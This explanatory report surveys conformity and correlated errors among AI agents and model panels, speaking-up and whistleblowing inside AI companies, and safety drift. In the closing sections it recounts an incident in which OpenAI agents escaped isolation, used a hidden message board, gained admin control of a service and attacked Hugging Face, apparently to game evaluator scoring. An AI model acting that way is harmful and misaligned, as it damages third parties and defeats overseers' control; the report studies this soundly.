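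The highest rate, 47.2%, came when the other agents had been wrong in earlier rounds but now gave the correct answer. Weng and colleagues also count a wrong answer in this situation as conformity, but the model is rejecting the group's current answer, so distrust would be a better name.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used a stricter measure. They tested 12 models on nine tasks, kept only the questions each model had answered correctly alone, and counted only switches to the majority's wrong answer. With seven unanimous peers, the models conformed 13.3% of the time, well below Asch's figure. Like people, the models conformed more on harder tasks.

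The effect of an ally did not carry over to the models. When one of the seven peers gave the correct answer, average conformity was practically unchanged at 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the peers who gave it were close to losing their majority.

Like people, the models conformed more to a majority from their own group, though the effect was weaker. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people conformed 58% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to another, compared with 32% when nobody mentioned groups. When Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue", the models conformed 16.4% of the time to a Blue majority and 4.2% to a Green one. The labels were arbitrary, so they gave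 no good reason to favour answers from Blue peers.

These were open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, much weaker than today's best. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed how often it preferred each word. One sentence described hikers looking forward to a "____ view" from a summit. The model then chose between its favourite word and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen the alternative.

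If the alternative was another word the model had often used, one other participant raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. If the model had never used the word, ten participants raised its share by 30 points when it was close in meaning to the favourite, but did not raise it when the meaning was very different. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. Asch found a similar levelling-off in people, at about three participants.

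Most of these shifts were not errors, because several words could suit the sentence. The results suggest that a false consensus can easily shift a strong model between answers it already rates as plausible, but they don't show that it would give an obviously wrong one.

### Do models try to fit in?

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative conformity, which seems less likely in language models than informational conformity because they have no friendships to protect. A group had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. The researchers told each model which fruit it privately preferred and that the colleagues it had consulted preferred the other. They then changed one sentence, which described the ballot as either secret or open to the whole group.

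Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was open. A fifth, GPT-5.1, hardly responded to the open ballot but conformed more when the vote would count towards its performance review. Five models also conformed more when their colleagues had seen the room and knew its lighting, which is informational conformity.

The open ballot gave the models no new information about fruit, so the distinction from human psychology predicts their behaviour well, but this doesn't show that they wanted acceptance. They may have learned from human writing how people vote when others are watching, or taken the sentence about the ballot as a hint of what the researchers expected. Bito and colleagues also found that the two kinds of pressure changed the early layers of one Llama model in different ways, but that analysis is unfinished.

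### Agreement without influence

Copies of one model can agree without influencing each other. They have the same training and internal settings, so if one misreads a safety report, the others will probably misread it too. To show conformity, a researcher therefore has to know what each agent would have answered alone.

Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of a panel. Suppose five reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

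10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

If five reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and four of them add nothing. Real panels fall between this and full independence. Suppose all five get the same 5% of cases wrong, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to be wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, nearly six times as often as if all their errors were independent.

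Researchers summarise the loss by estimating how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel:

equivalent independent votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The answer is n if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping. Their results were:

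| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping. If their correlation is 0.39, even an infinitely large panel would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

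Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. GPT, Claude and Grok made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation barely changed on their main test, which suggests that strong models don't share errors there simply because they fail on the same hard cases.

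People also share errors, though apparently fewer. Kohli's equivalent figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison may favour people, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 annotators. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

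### When a panel is worth having

A panel can do worse than its best member. On Kohli's three datasets, the best single model roughly matched the panel once and beat it twice, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On questions they got wrong, models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every one of its members. Also, a company without trusted answers to test against may not know which model is best.

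Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If three AI auditors from different companies approve a hiring tool, an employer should therefore not treat their approvals as three independent audits. The same applies to three human auditors who use the same dataset and fairness software.

Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also distort comparisons between systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while one that allowed for shared errors did not.

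In safety reviews, a company could investigate whenever any reviewer objects, rather than only when a majority does. In the Colombian study, at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, although the vote often failed to select it. Investigating every objection would also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of safe systems, at least one will object to 41% of them.

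A senior reviewer could in principle notice when a lone objector has the better argument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* by having AI agents act as chairs for an AI conference. For each of 118 real papers, the agents read one detailed review that supported the conference's actual decision and three vague reviews that recommended the opposite. One chair wrote a recommendation and a second made the final decision.

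Across eight models, the final decision followed the vague majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% with Claude Opus 5 to 71% with GLM-5.3. Agents that read only the paper reached the same decision 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 percentage points. The second chair agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases, so the extra layer of approval provided almost no independent check.

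### Remedies for group judgement

The simplest remedy for conformity is to collect private votes before any discussion. Soffer and colleagues recommend this for AI agents but did not test it. Bito and colleagues' secret ballot offers indirect support, although the models in that study already had information about their peers' preferences. But private votes can't remove shared errors. Kohli's judges classified the sentences independently and still made the same mistakes.

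Janis suggested asking a group member to play devil's advocate. *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1994) similarly recommends encouraging intellectual conflict while reducing the pressure to protect the group's identity. Results with AI have been discouraging so far. One correct dissenter made no difference on average in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, a single dissenter helped Llama3-70B but raised Qwen2-72B's error rate from about 30% to 40% when the majority had earned its trust. An assigned dissenter would be a harder test, because it would have to object even when the majority was right.

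The dissenter's identity can also matter. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed a wrong majority of six AI peers 20.0% of the time when one human peer gave the right answer, and followed the group 17.4% of the time when all seven peers were AI systems and wrong. A company that adds a human to an AI panel should therefore count the human's vote directly, or give the human the final decision, instead of relying on an AI chair to weigh the vote fairly.

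Asking models to reason before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% in the same study. Asking them to double-check an answer had less consistent effects. In Weng and colleagues' test with previously reliable peers, it lowered Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%.

When Xie and colleagues told the chairs to decide independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes, majority-following fell from 48% to 28%. But when a detailed majority recommendation matched the conference's real decision, the chairs' agreement with it also fell, from 99% to 91%.

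Mixing different kinds of models addresses shared errors more directly. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six stronger ones, which raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. Its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on a general test and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a safety test. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone scored 93.3% on the general test, so independence does not always compensate for weaker judgement.

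In Kohli's study, cleverer ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing a panel on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on it. A company could use such a test to find mistakes the panel's members share, compare the panel with its best member and choose a voting rule.

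### Explaining the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Soffer and colleagues cite the incident as an example of social pressure among agents. The agents called themselves "the swarm" and were under strong pressure to conform to the group's emerging norms.

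This resembles groupthink in that a close-knit group with a shared identity made a bad decision. But METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators would score them. Agents with the same training and goal might have chosen the attack separately, and the board may only have given them the means to carry it out.

To test the social explanation, investigators could rerun the evaluation with some agents unable to read the board. If these agents attempted the attack just as often, conformity would explain little. If they attempted it less often, investigators could give other agents only the technical information from the board, without the messages about loyalty or what the group was doing. If agents who saw the full board attempted the attack more often than those given only the technical information, that would be good evidence of social pressure.

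A claim that groupthink led an AI company's managers to release an unsafe model would have to rest on records, because nobody can rerun the meeting. The most useful records would show what each person thought beforehand and whether anyone withdrew or withheld a doubt because of the group. An investigator would also need to compare the decision with better ones made by equally close-knit teams, and consider whether commercial pressure alone could explain it. A unanimous vote would be weak evidence of groupthink, because managers who had all read the same flawed test report might have agreed without meeting.

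## Speaking up about risks inside AI companies

An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe to release may keep quiet even if her colleagues have done nothing to change her mind. She may expect them to find her obstructive, or worry that she will lose a promotion or her job if she objects. Organisational psychologists have concentrated on how colleagues are likely to react, while AI company employees who campaign for a right to speak have focused on contracts and retaliation.

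### Psychological safety and employee silence

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks. These risks include admitting a mistake and questioning a plan that everyone else likes.

Employee silence means deliberately withholding an honest opinion from someone who could act on it. Lainidi (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, takes the definition from a 2001 paper by Pinder and Harlos. By this definition, an engineer is silent if she tells only her friends about a dangerous flaw, but not if she has no concerns.

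Trust and psychological safety are closely related but distinct. According to Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, trust is about whether you would give other people the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety is about whether you expect them to give it to you. An engineer may trust her manager's technical judgement completely and still expect him to sneer at her question.

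Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* summarises an article in which Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey explain that people in a psychologically safe team expect to hear hard truths and may not enjoy it. They add that psychological safety doesn't protect anyone from layoffs and that a law can't create it. An employee may therefore have a legal right to report a danger and still dread the next team meeting, or may speak freely in her team and have no protection if the company dismisses her.

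### What psychological safety predicts

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much the teams said they learned from mistakes and feedback, but 35% of the variation in how managers outside the teams rated their learning. Edmondson warned that a survey of one company at one time could not establish causes, and that the data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from trust.

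Frazier and colleagues later combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. After correction for measurement error, the average correlations with psychological safety were:

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice (raising ideas or concerns) | 0.31 | – |
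| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The correlation between psychological safety and speaking up is the most relevant to AI risk, and it is modest. Its square is about 0.10, so psychological safety accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how much people speak up.

Some of the larger figures may be inflated. For individuals, the correlation between psychological safety and task performance was 0.40 when someone rated performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure. It was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones. Neither difference was statistically significant for groups. Researchers have also relied heavily on questionnaires. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covered 217 studies, which all used self-reports and did not observe behaviour.

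Voice may also be the wrong outcome to measure. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a further meta-analysis, found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence, so people who speak up often are only slightly less likely to hold something back. An engineer might report a dozen bugs a week but never mention her doubts about selling the product to the police. Psychological safety was more strongly related to silence than to voice, while voice depended more on whether people thought they could make a difference. *When is silence golden*, another meta-analysis, found a similar pattern.

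Speaking up doesn't ensure that anyone listens. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents and found that crew members had voiced safety concerns in all but two. Every flight in the sample ended in an accident, so the recordings can't show how many accidents such warnings prevent. But the finding means a company can't assume that every failure happened because people kept silent.

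### Discussing AI ethics over a card game

Researchers rarely get to observe ethics discussions inside AI companies because they involve confidential products. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder, Dabbish and colleagues avoided this problem by asking existing teams to discuss imaginary products, then interviewing the members about how their usual conversations differed.

The 16 participants came from three teams at two technology companies and from a group of activists who campaign on police and prison technology. They played *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game modelled on party games such as Apples to Apples. One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players respond with cards that name a user or an event, such as a blind user, a random crash or a plague of locusts, and the group discusses what might happen. Each team played for an hour and a half, and 15 participants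 then gave individual interviews.

Company employees said that "scope" limited what they could raise at work. A concern was out of scope if the team didn't expect to act on it. This could happen because time was short, engineers dismissed the harm as an edge case, discussion soon turned to technical fixes, or some staff considered ethics the job of a specialist committee. One participant described colleagues who ignored concerns about the climate impact of language models because the company had told them to use the models.

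Calling a concern out of scope lets a team set it aside without arguing that it is wrong. Widder and colleagues describe this as a softer way of dismissing criticism. The practice also helps explain the narrow set of concerns that Ahlawat and colleagues call "minimum viable ethics".

Participants also paid attention to who was in the room. One said it was easier to talk during the game because nothing she said would affect her pay. Another mentioned worker exploitation and the surveillance software on company laptops, but said she would not have done so in front of managers. Seniority, gender and technical background mattered too. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken instead.

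The evidence about managers is limited because no team played both with and without one. The only team that played with its manager reported no self-censorship, but its members did ethics reviews for a living, so they had unusual permission to criticise. The team also had only three members, and the manager might have been able to guess who said what in the published interviews.

The game broadened the conversation. In one session, the "random crashes" card prompted a man to tell his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it before, although the team often discussed the safety of physical systems. Other players discovered that colleagues shared their concerns, and one said she had learned who her "allies" were.

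Players did not expect the game to change their products. They had spoken freely because the products were imaginary, and one recalled that during earlier training people became defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that such games are unlikely to change products directly, but may help employees find allies for later action. Nikolas Martelaro, one of the researchers, helped create the game, which makes the sceptical conclusion more credible. The researchers didn't follow the teams afterwards, so it is unknown whether any alliances lasted or achieved anything.

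### Is the problem fear or power?

One objection to improving a team's climate is that employees may be right to fear speaking up. If a company can dismiss someone for obstructing a launch, it can still do so after her manager learns to listen politely. The manager's training may even harm her by encouraging her to take a risk she had rightly avoided.

Responsible-AI staff have particular reason to worry. Deng and colleagues found several studies in which people in design, user-facing and policy roles in this work lacked job security. Meredith Whittaker left Google after organising against its military drone work and its handling of sexual harassment. Timnit Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models, and says Google fired her.

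A randomised trial in a global healthcare company offers some support for the objection. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, encouraged some managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings about each employee's needs. They encouraged others to hold the same meetings but focus on tasks, and a control group received neither instruction. Fernandez Castro reports results for 544 teams. The meetings about needs raised team psychological safety by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, or 14% of a standard deviation. The gain was 4.9 points among teams that started with the lowest scores.

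The team score came from questions about whether colleagues valued different perspectives and whether it felt safe to give them feedback. A separate question asked whether employees felt free to speak their minds "without fear of negative consequences". The estimated gain on that question was 0.1 points and not statistically significant. This fits the objection, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 1.9 points, so the trial can't rule out an improvement as large as the gain in the team score.

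The usual reply is that climate and power both matter. A simple model shows how they could interact. Suppose an employee speaks up only if:

p × B > r × L + s

Here p is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and B is how much she values that change. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation, L is what she would lose, and s is the social downside of annoying her colleagues.

Suppose p is 0.2, B is 50, r is 0.04, L is 200 and s is 6. The expected benefit of speaking up (pB) is 10 and the expected harm to her (rL + s) is 14, so she stays silent. If a friendlier team reduces s to 1, the expected harm falls to 9 and she speaks up. If layoffs then double r, the chance of retaliation, the expected harm rises to 17 and she stays silent again. Even without the layoffs, she would stay silent on the friendlier team if she lost influence over launches and p fell to 0.1, because the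 expected benefit would be only 5.

The model is only an illustration, but it fits the finding that psychological safety is more closely related to silence, while perceived impact is more closely related to voice. It also suggests that a manager can quickly reduce the social penalty for speaking up, whereas only the company or the law can reduce what an employee stands to lose. According to *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, psychological safety and the relationship with a manager are both key to whether employees feel able to raise ethical concerns. Employees with full legal protection may still need a manager who doesn't take offence at their questions.

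### Non-disparagement terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth far more than a year's salary. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It released former employees from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had made the same promise to them.

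On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks
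- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support a culture of open criticism, while protecting trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The four signatories then working at OpenAI all remained anonymous. This is consistent with the power objection, because they still depended on OpenAI for their pay and careers, even though it had already changed its terms for people who left.

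Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. These changes make it less risky to speak out after leaving, but do much less for employees who want to object and stay.

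### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain current employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company.

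Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting risks. They must update the person who made a report every month, and share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. In principle, these rules address companies' failure to listen as well as employees' failure to speak up, although a company could meet the monthly requirement with uninformative updates.

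The law's special protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is generally one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds that a hiring model rejects qualified older applicants would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report legal violations.

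Deng and colleagues found that the people who label training data often have few ways to object to instructions that may build in bias. Many are contractors who work for outside vendors, under tight deadlines and with little direct contact with the AI team.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors as well as employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would protect reports about violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not make workers sign these rights away.

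### Measuring whether staff use the channels

Public data on how often AI company staff use internal reporting channels are scarce. From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised summaries of the reports their office receives, but these will not show how many concerns employees raised inside their companies.

The number of internal reports would be hard to interpret. In a hospital study that Edmondson published in 1996, nurses in one team found it natural to report a medication error, while nurses in another described being put on trial for one. If both teams made the same number of errors, the frightened team would probably report fewer and look safer. Likewise, a company with no internal reports might have safe products, or staff who did not trust the reporting channel.

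A company could run an anonymous survey asking employees whether they had noticed a serious risk in the past year, whether they had reported it and, if not, why. If 40 people had noticed one and only 10 had reported it, managers would know that silence was a problem. The reasons would help them decide whether to change how teams respond, strengthen protection against retaliation or give reviewers more influence over launches. The company could also publish how many reports led to an investigation or a change, so that employees could judge whether speaking up was worth the risk.

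## Safety culture and the gradual acceptance of warning signs

An employee's warning about a danger may change nothing, even if it goes through the proper channel and managers investigate it. This can happen when people have seen the same problem many times without serious harm and have come to regard it as normal. Researchers have described this process in space flight, nuclear power and aviation, and some now argue that it is also happening at AI companies.

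### Safety culture and the *Challenger* disaster

Safety culture is the shared beliefs, habits and expectations that shape how people in an organisation deal with danger. The term spread after advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their analysis of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It covers more than psychological safety. In a hospital with a strong safety culture, a nurse would feel able to report a faulty pump, and managers would also take it out of use, even if that meant postponing an operation.

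Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people come to treat a breach of safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber seals called O-rings had to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. After several earlier flights, engineers found that gas had eroded the seals. They recorded the damage openly, but each safe return made it easier to believe that some erosion was acceptable.

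On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because freezing weather might stop the boosters' seals from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe, rejecting the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives. The distinction affects the remedy, because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk but not one who doesn't see it.

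An organisation can also ignore a warning without coming to see it as normal. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give the example of Silicon Valley Bank in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies lessons from past disasters to AI. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when customers withdrew their money. Kroll and colleagues blame a culture that rejected information that threatened growth. In Vaughan's cases, by contrast, a series of harmless episodes reassured people.

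### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee (interactive complexity), and one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to step in (tight coupling). Perrow called these "normal accidents". They may be rare, but the system's design makes them possible.

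His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other readings were confusing or contradictory, and the operators had not been trained for this combination of faults, so they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor.

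Extra safety devices may not help, because they can also interact with other components and with each other. Ten components form 45 possible pairs, and adding ten safety devices raises the total to 190.

Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to be exceptions, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which did dangerous work with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. As Kroll and colleagues explain, such organisations investigate small irregularities instead of tolerating them, value maintenance as well as new products, and have staff check each other's work. They share responsibility for safety widely but are clear about who takes each decision.

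Perrow doubted that any organisation could meet the conflicting demands of a complex, tightly coupled system. Staff have to follow orders instantly because there is no time for debate, but they also have to improvise because nobody at the top can foresee every problem. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, replied that a shared culture makes both possible, because people with the same training and assumptions can act independently but consistently. On an aircraft carrier, a junior sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck can stop a landing without asking an officer.

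The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain away the other's evidence. A supporter of Perrow can say that an aircraft carrier with a good safety record was lucky, while a high-reliability theorist can say that an organisation that had an accident was never highly reliable. Scott Sagan's 1993 history of US nuclear weapons gave Perrow some support. The weapons had never detonated by accident, but Sagan found a series of dangerous near misses.

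Both sides could accept that good management makes accidents less frequent. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 0.2%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 30 years would then fall from 45% to 6%. This is a large improvement, but a 6% chance of an irreversible catastrophe may still be a good reason not to build the system. Perrow wanted the United States to abandon nuclear power.

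### The argument that AI companies are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to drift towards disaster, however capable their models become. Their argument has four premises:

1. Organisations that manage dangerous technology under competitive pressure come to accept growing risks through four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened independent oversight.
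2. These mechanisms preceded the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters.
3. All four are present in AI companies.
4. Safety procedures offer limited protection, because drift can occur while everyone is following them.

Production pressure makes caution look like an obstacle. After repeated delays to the launch schedule, NASA expected worried engineers to prove *Challenger* was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. Barkett and colleagues say that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, has shifted the burden of proof in AI in the same way. They offer little evidence for this. The works they cite include a 2014 book on superintelligence and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, neither of which can show how companies decide on releases today.

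False assurance comes from treating a run of successes as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues call this inference invalid, but it would be fairer to call it weak. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, 24 shuttle missions had returned safely. If every mission had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns would still have been:

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

The space shuttle's record was compatible with losing a crew about once in 25 flights. An AI company has even less evidence to rely on, because each new model differs from the last. Boeing also put too much weight on a past record with the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had told regulators that the system's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed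 in important ways.

Structural secrecy means that the division of labour and layers of management keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. Eighteen months before a valve stuck open in the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio. Engineers at the company that made both reactors recommended clearer instructions for operators, but these did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

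Barkett and colleagues suggest that safety researchers' concerns may fail to reach or influence those who decide on releases at AI companies, and cite researchers who resigned in protest. One was Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 and accused it of letting safety culture "take a back seat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025). His complaint was about priorities, however, and leaders can understand a concern and still reject it.

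Oversight weakens when regulators rely on the companies they supervise. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety analysis on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled objections from some of the agency's own engineers. Similarly, AI companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies, and outside evaluators such as METR generally need the companies' cooperation. This is the easiest of the four comparisons to confirm from public documents.

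Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are at greater risk than NASA or Boeing, because the companies are young, their systems are hard to understand and the industry has no mature safety standards. The lack of standards also creates a difficulty for the theory, because a company without a standard may be reckless but has nothing to drift away from. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had moved away from a known requirement that hot gas should not damage the seals.

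Even where the industry has no agreed standards, researchers can compare a company's actions with its own policies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's rules required a temporary pause in development.

### Disasters are a biased sample

A study of three disasters can't show how often drift ends in disaster, because it leaves out the organisations that drifted and survived. It can't even show that drift raises the risk. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies show all four mechanisms, and disasters happen at nine of those 900 and at one of the other 100. Someone who studied only the ten disasters would find the mechanisms in nine of them, but the disaster rate would be 1% both with and without the mechanisms.

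Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often they lead to failure. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, whereas organisations that have not failed seldom open their records. They also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies, which found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. This makes it more likely that AI companies normalise deviance too. But if the behaviour is this common, its presence alone does little to predict which company will have a disaster.

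Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite bias, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. A fair test would compare organisations that failed with ones that didn't, all doing similar work under similar pressure.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies that revise their safety policies may be either lowering their standards or learning from experience. AI failures are harder to recognise and measure than an eroded seal, so the comparison with engineering is imperfect. People in AI are also much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing staff were, but awareness may not be enough. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote after the Hugging Face intrusion that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent one.

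To distinguish drift from learning, Barkett and colleagues propose tracking how companies change their published safety policies. They would expect drifting companies to loosen their rules, particularly around competitive events such as a rival's release, and learning companies to change their rules after new safety evidence emerges, making thresholds stricter or more precise.

This is a good test, but it needs a baseline because rivals release models so often. Suppose major releases occur at random, once every 20 days on average. The chance that at least one occurred in the 30 days before any given policy change is:

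1 − e^(−30/20) ≈ 0.78

More than three-quarters of changes would therefore follow a rival's release even if the two were unrelated. Researchers could check whether companies loosen rules after a release more often than they tighten them. The people who classify each change should not know its date, since their expectations might bias them.

Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the accounts of former employees, such as Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. These accounts may include details that no policy document would. But people who left in protest are more likely to speak publicly than people who were satisfied, and former colleagues may have formed their views together. Interviews with staff who stayed would help correct for this.

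### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face lets us examine the argument inside one company. The earlier discussion of conformity covered why OpenAI's agents joined the attack, while this one covers what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand and why they did not stop it.

According to a timeline OpenAI published in August 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in May in an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many were not allowed to use the internet. By late May, some had found a way online, and an OpenAI team had seen both forbidden internet access and an agent using the service as a message board.

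On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and discovered that agents were using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' heavy activity made the service unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the weakness they had found and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

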